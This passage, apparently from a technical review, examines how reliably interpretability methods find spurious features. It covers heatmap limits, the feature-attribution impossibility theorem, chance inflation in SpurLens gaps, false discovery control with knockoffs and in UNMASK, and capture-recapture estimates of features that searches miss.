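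On 3dshapes, a set of computer-drawn solid objects, the classifier's accuracy from heatmaps was at least 98.7%. It was almost as accurate on images from other classes that lacked the signal, where a person would see nothing unusual. On dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, its accuracy from heatmaps was between 72% and 83%, and fell to between 59% and 69% on images from other classes that lacked the signal.

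The reply also weakens the similarity scores as evidence. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for a known signal, compared with 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found that pairs of random images score close to zero, so what a score means seems to depend heavily on the images.

But the classifier was trained on networks with the same planted signal, an advantage that someone searching for an unknown feature wouldn't have. It may also have learned other differences between networks trained on altered and unaltered pictures. Cardozo and colleagues show that the information exists in simple cases, but they don't provide a way to use it on a single network with an unknown feature.

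### An impossibility theorem for heatmaps

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some heatmap methods can do no better than guessing at whether a model responds to a feature. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the values it assigns to all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, the value it assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's function.

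Suppose a model's only feature is the brightness of a watermark, which is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to equal the model's output at 0.8 minus its output at 0.

- Model P's output rises from 0 to 2 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 2. The method reports 2, although small changes around 0.8 have no effect.
- Model Q's output falls from 1 to 0 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then climbs steadily and passes 1 at 0.8. The method reports 0, although every small change around 0.8 has an effect.

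The theorem shows that such pairs exist for any behaviours a person might want to tell apart. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the person cares about, and that the model is flexible enough to vary freely outside that range, as ordinary neural networks are. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that a typical trained network will mislead anyone. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is correct for sufficiently small changes.

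In experiments on three sets of small images, all the methods, including the gradient, performed close to random guessing. This suggests the theorem is relevant in practice, but the features were single pixels, and a method that fails on pixels could still identify a whole watermark.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, then n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

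1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. This is a good reason to add or remove a watermark as a unit, as editing tests do, instead of varying its pixels separately.

### The largest of many gaps

Running the model on many images creates a different risk of false findings. SpurLens, for example, measures up to 32 suggested candidates per object and keeps the one with the largest effect. This kind of search will return a candidate even if none of them matters.

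Suppose that a model recognises an object in 90% of images, whatever else they show. A gap compares two sets of 50 images, so its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.06, or 6 points

The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean. Chance alone would therefore produce a largest gap of about 12 points, and the candidate with that gap would look like a spurious feature.

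Hosseini and colleagues calculated a random baseline for SpurLens from the largest gap in 16 random rankings, which measures this effect directly. The table shows the reported recognition gap minus this baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | HardImageNet | COCO | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 − 5.3 = 0.6 | 15.2 − 8.7 = 6.5 | 6.7 − 5.0 = 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 − 8.5 = 6.5 | 14.8 − 8.6 = 6.2 | 17.7 − 9.4 = 8.3 |
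| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 − 7.4 = 5.8 | 16.0 − 8.4 = 7.6 | 15.7 − 8.4 = 7.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 − 9.1 = 3.5 | 20.4 − 10.6 = 9.8 | 11.9 − 8.3 = 3.6 |

The remainder is less than half of the reported gap in all 12 cases, but it probably understates the real effect. If one candidate has a real gap of 15 points and the others have none, that candidate will usually win, and chance will add little to its score. On average, the largest real gap should lie between the remainder and the reported gap, if the random rankings vary as much as the real ones.

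The random baseline may be too low because it uses 16 random rankings, while the list began with 32 suggestions. Using 32 independent rankings would raise the baseline by about a sixth, enough to exceed the reported gap for Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet. But filtering shortens the list, and related suggestions such as "tree" and "branch" produce similar rankings, so the effective number of independent rankings may be closer to 16 than to 32.

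HardImageNet's original ranking avoids this inflation because people chose its spurious features beforehand. Its average gap for Qwen2-VL was 5.8 points, almost the same as SpurLens's 5.9, but it is much better evidence that the model does worse when an object's usual surroundings are missing.

Results for single classes need more caution than averages. For OpenAI's GPT-5, SpurLens reports a gap of 22.7 points between images of gymnastic horizontal bars with and without a foam pit, which is hard to attribute to chance. For seat belts with and without a headrest, it reports a gap of 2.0 points, or one image in 50.

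The baseline covers only recognition, so false detections need a separate calculation. Suppose a model wrongly reports the object in 1% of images, with or without the feature. The gap in error rate between two sets of 50 images then has a standard error of 2 percentage points, but the normal approximation is poor because most sets contain no errors or only one. Using exact probabilities, we find that the largest of 32 independent gaps averages about 4 points. The candidate with the largest gap would typically have two false detections among its top 50 images and none among its bottom 50. It would seem to increase the error rate many times over, even though the true rate is 1% in both sets.

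On the 100 ImageNet classes, the reported false-detection gaps range from 5.1 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 17.4 for LLaVA-v1.6. Chance can't explain the larger gaps, but it could account for much of the smallest. Ratios such as GPT-4o-mini's 26-fold increase are less reliable than the gaps, because selecting for the largest gap favours candidates whose lower rate happens to be close to zero.

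### Confirming a finding on new images

The simplest remedy is to choose the feature on one set of images and measure it on another. A candidate chosen because of a chance gap has an expected gap of zero on the new images. With 50 images in each group, however, a single gap has to reach about 12 points before its 95% interval excludes zero, so a real gap of 10 points would usually fail the test. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 140 images per group. Differences such as object size will also recur if the new images come from the same source.

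Bootstrap intervals show how much a gap depends on the particular images used to measure it. Researchers draw images at random from the ones they have, allowing repeats, recalculate the gap, and do this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the results vary. But the usual interval treats the feature as if the researchers had chosen it in advance. If they test 32 independent candidates that have no effect, there is an 81% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. SPELUNKA, which applies such intervals to words in captions, has the same problem. If it tested 200 words with no real shift, about ten would pass this step, although its minimum shift size would remove some of them.

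A strict correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of candidates. In the example with 32 candidates, a gap would then have to reach about 19 points. Many researchers prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. With a 10% target, about one in ten reported findings may be false, but researchers miss fewer real ones.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this idea to sparse features with a technique called knockoffs. The study used features from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

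1. Keep the 512 most active of the 32,768 sparse features.
2. Create a fake copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but provide no extra information about the label.
3. Train a classifier on the real and fake features together. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
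4. Choose the lowest threshold t for which (1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) is no more than 0.1, and keep the features that score at least t.

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive scores are due to chance. With a threshold of 0.158, the method kept 129 features. The rule implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 9.3%.

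The guarantee holds only if the copies imitate the features correctly. Enkhbayar assumed that the features follow a normal distribution, which fits poorly because sparse features are often exactly zero. The guarantee also applies to the average over many repetitions, but the experiment used one random seed, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false. Some of the other 383 features, which Enkhbayar suggests are noise, may have real associations that are too weak for a strict test to detect.

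The most important limit for spurious features is that a finding counts as "false" only if the feature carries no information about the label. In hummingbird pictures, a feature for bird feeders would pass this test, and so would one for bills. Controlling the false discovery rate removes accidental correlations, but it can't show whether the classifier uses a feature or whether the feature belongs to the object.

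### From a correlation to an effect

In October 2026, Guo, Li and Chen published *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, which examines whether the scores people use to find sparse features predict what happens when they change those features. The paper proves that, in general, the scores can't determine the effect, because ordinary data don't show how a model responds to combinations of activity that never occur in those data.

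In a simple case, two parts of a network always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first part correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone does not change the output. If a feeder and a patch of red flowers appeared in exactly the same pictures, their features could behave this way.

The experiments covered four language models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The researchers chose features using 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. They switched off one feature at a time and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction. Among cases with a measurable effect, predictions from the gradient were right 91% to 97% of the time, while predictions from a correlation-based score were right 17% to 35% of the time. The second range is below half mainly because the researchers counted predictions of no change as wrong.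 The score often predicted no change because it used only the last word of the prompt.

For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The gradient also became unreliable for very large changes. Guo and colleagues tested no image models, but their proof doesn't depend on the type of input. A search that ranks sparse features by correlation therefore needs a separate test of the features' effect.

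*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) combined confirmation on new data with such a test to look for spurious features in text classifiers. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in the training data, but this doesn't show that a classifier relies on it.

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
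2. The program tests every pattern against every label on one part of the data and controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank divided by m, times the target rate, and keeps everything up to that point.
3. It tests the surviving patterns again on the other part of the data.
4. It checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong, as with feeders that have no hummingbird.
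5. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and the program measures whether the probability of the associated label falls.

Nine of ten patterns passed the last step for BERT, an older language model, and six passed for its successor RoBERTa. Both learned from the same data, so the difference comes from the models. On a sentiment task, the method found no pattern that the classifier used. This result is useful because the method's findings would be untrustworthy if it always reported a pattern.

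The final step is imprecise because the language model normally removes all the patterns in a text together, so one pattern can get credit for another's effect. Ravuru and Srivastava criticise SpurLens for measuring correlation instead of causal contribution. The criticism is fair, but their approach would be harder to apply to images, because checking that a feeder has gone from a picture takes a detector or a person, whereas a simple program can check that "never" has gone from a sentence.

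### Estimating what a search has missed

All these remedies apply to candidate features that a search has returned. For every method, the number of features it has missed is unknown, and different methods produce different lists, as happened with the two sets of labelled ImageNet features.

The overlap between two lists could give a rough estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish. For two searches,

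estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

This works only if finding a feature with one search doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. In the invented cases below, each search finds 50 of the 100 real features.

| How the searches are related | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 75 | 100 |
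| Both find 80% of the 50 easy features and 20% of the 50 hard ones | 34 | 66 | 74 |
| A finds 80% of objects and 20% of textures, and B the reverse | 16 | 84 | 156 |

In the second case, the estimate is that the searches missed eight features, but they missed 34. This is probably the usual situation, because most searches find large, common, easily named things more readily than subtle ones. When searches share this bias, the formula gives a lower bound. Searches designed to complement each other, such as one that uses captions and one that examines neurons, could instead lead to an overestimate.

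False findings also distort the estimate. If each search reported ten false features that the other didn't, the formula would give 60 × 60 / 25 = 144 instead of 100. Researchers would therefore have to confirm features before counting them.

They would also have to decide when two entries are the same. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4's lists overlapped with those of two other language models by 62% to 69%. Under a stricter rule, the overlap falls to between 42% and 52%. For Qwen 2.5 on HardImageNet, it falls from 69% to 49%. If GPT-4's list had 30 entries, the formula would give a total of about 43 under the looser rule and 61 under the stricter one. Either total would count plausible suggestions rather than features that a model uses. Language models also learn from similar text, so their lists could leave out the same features.

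Researchers could also estimate misses by planting features in a dataset before searching it. If they planted ten and the search recovered six, they could estimate that it finds about 60% of features of that kind. The estimate wouldn't extend to other kinds. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, so someone who had planted only tags and stripes would have concluded that TCAV misses nothing.
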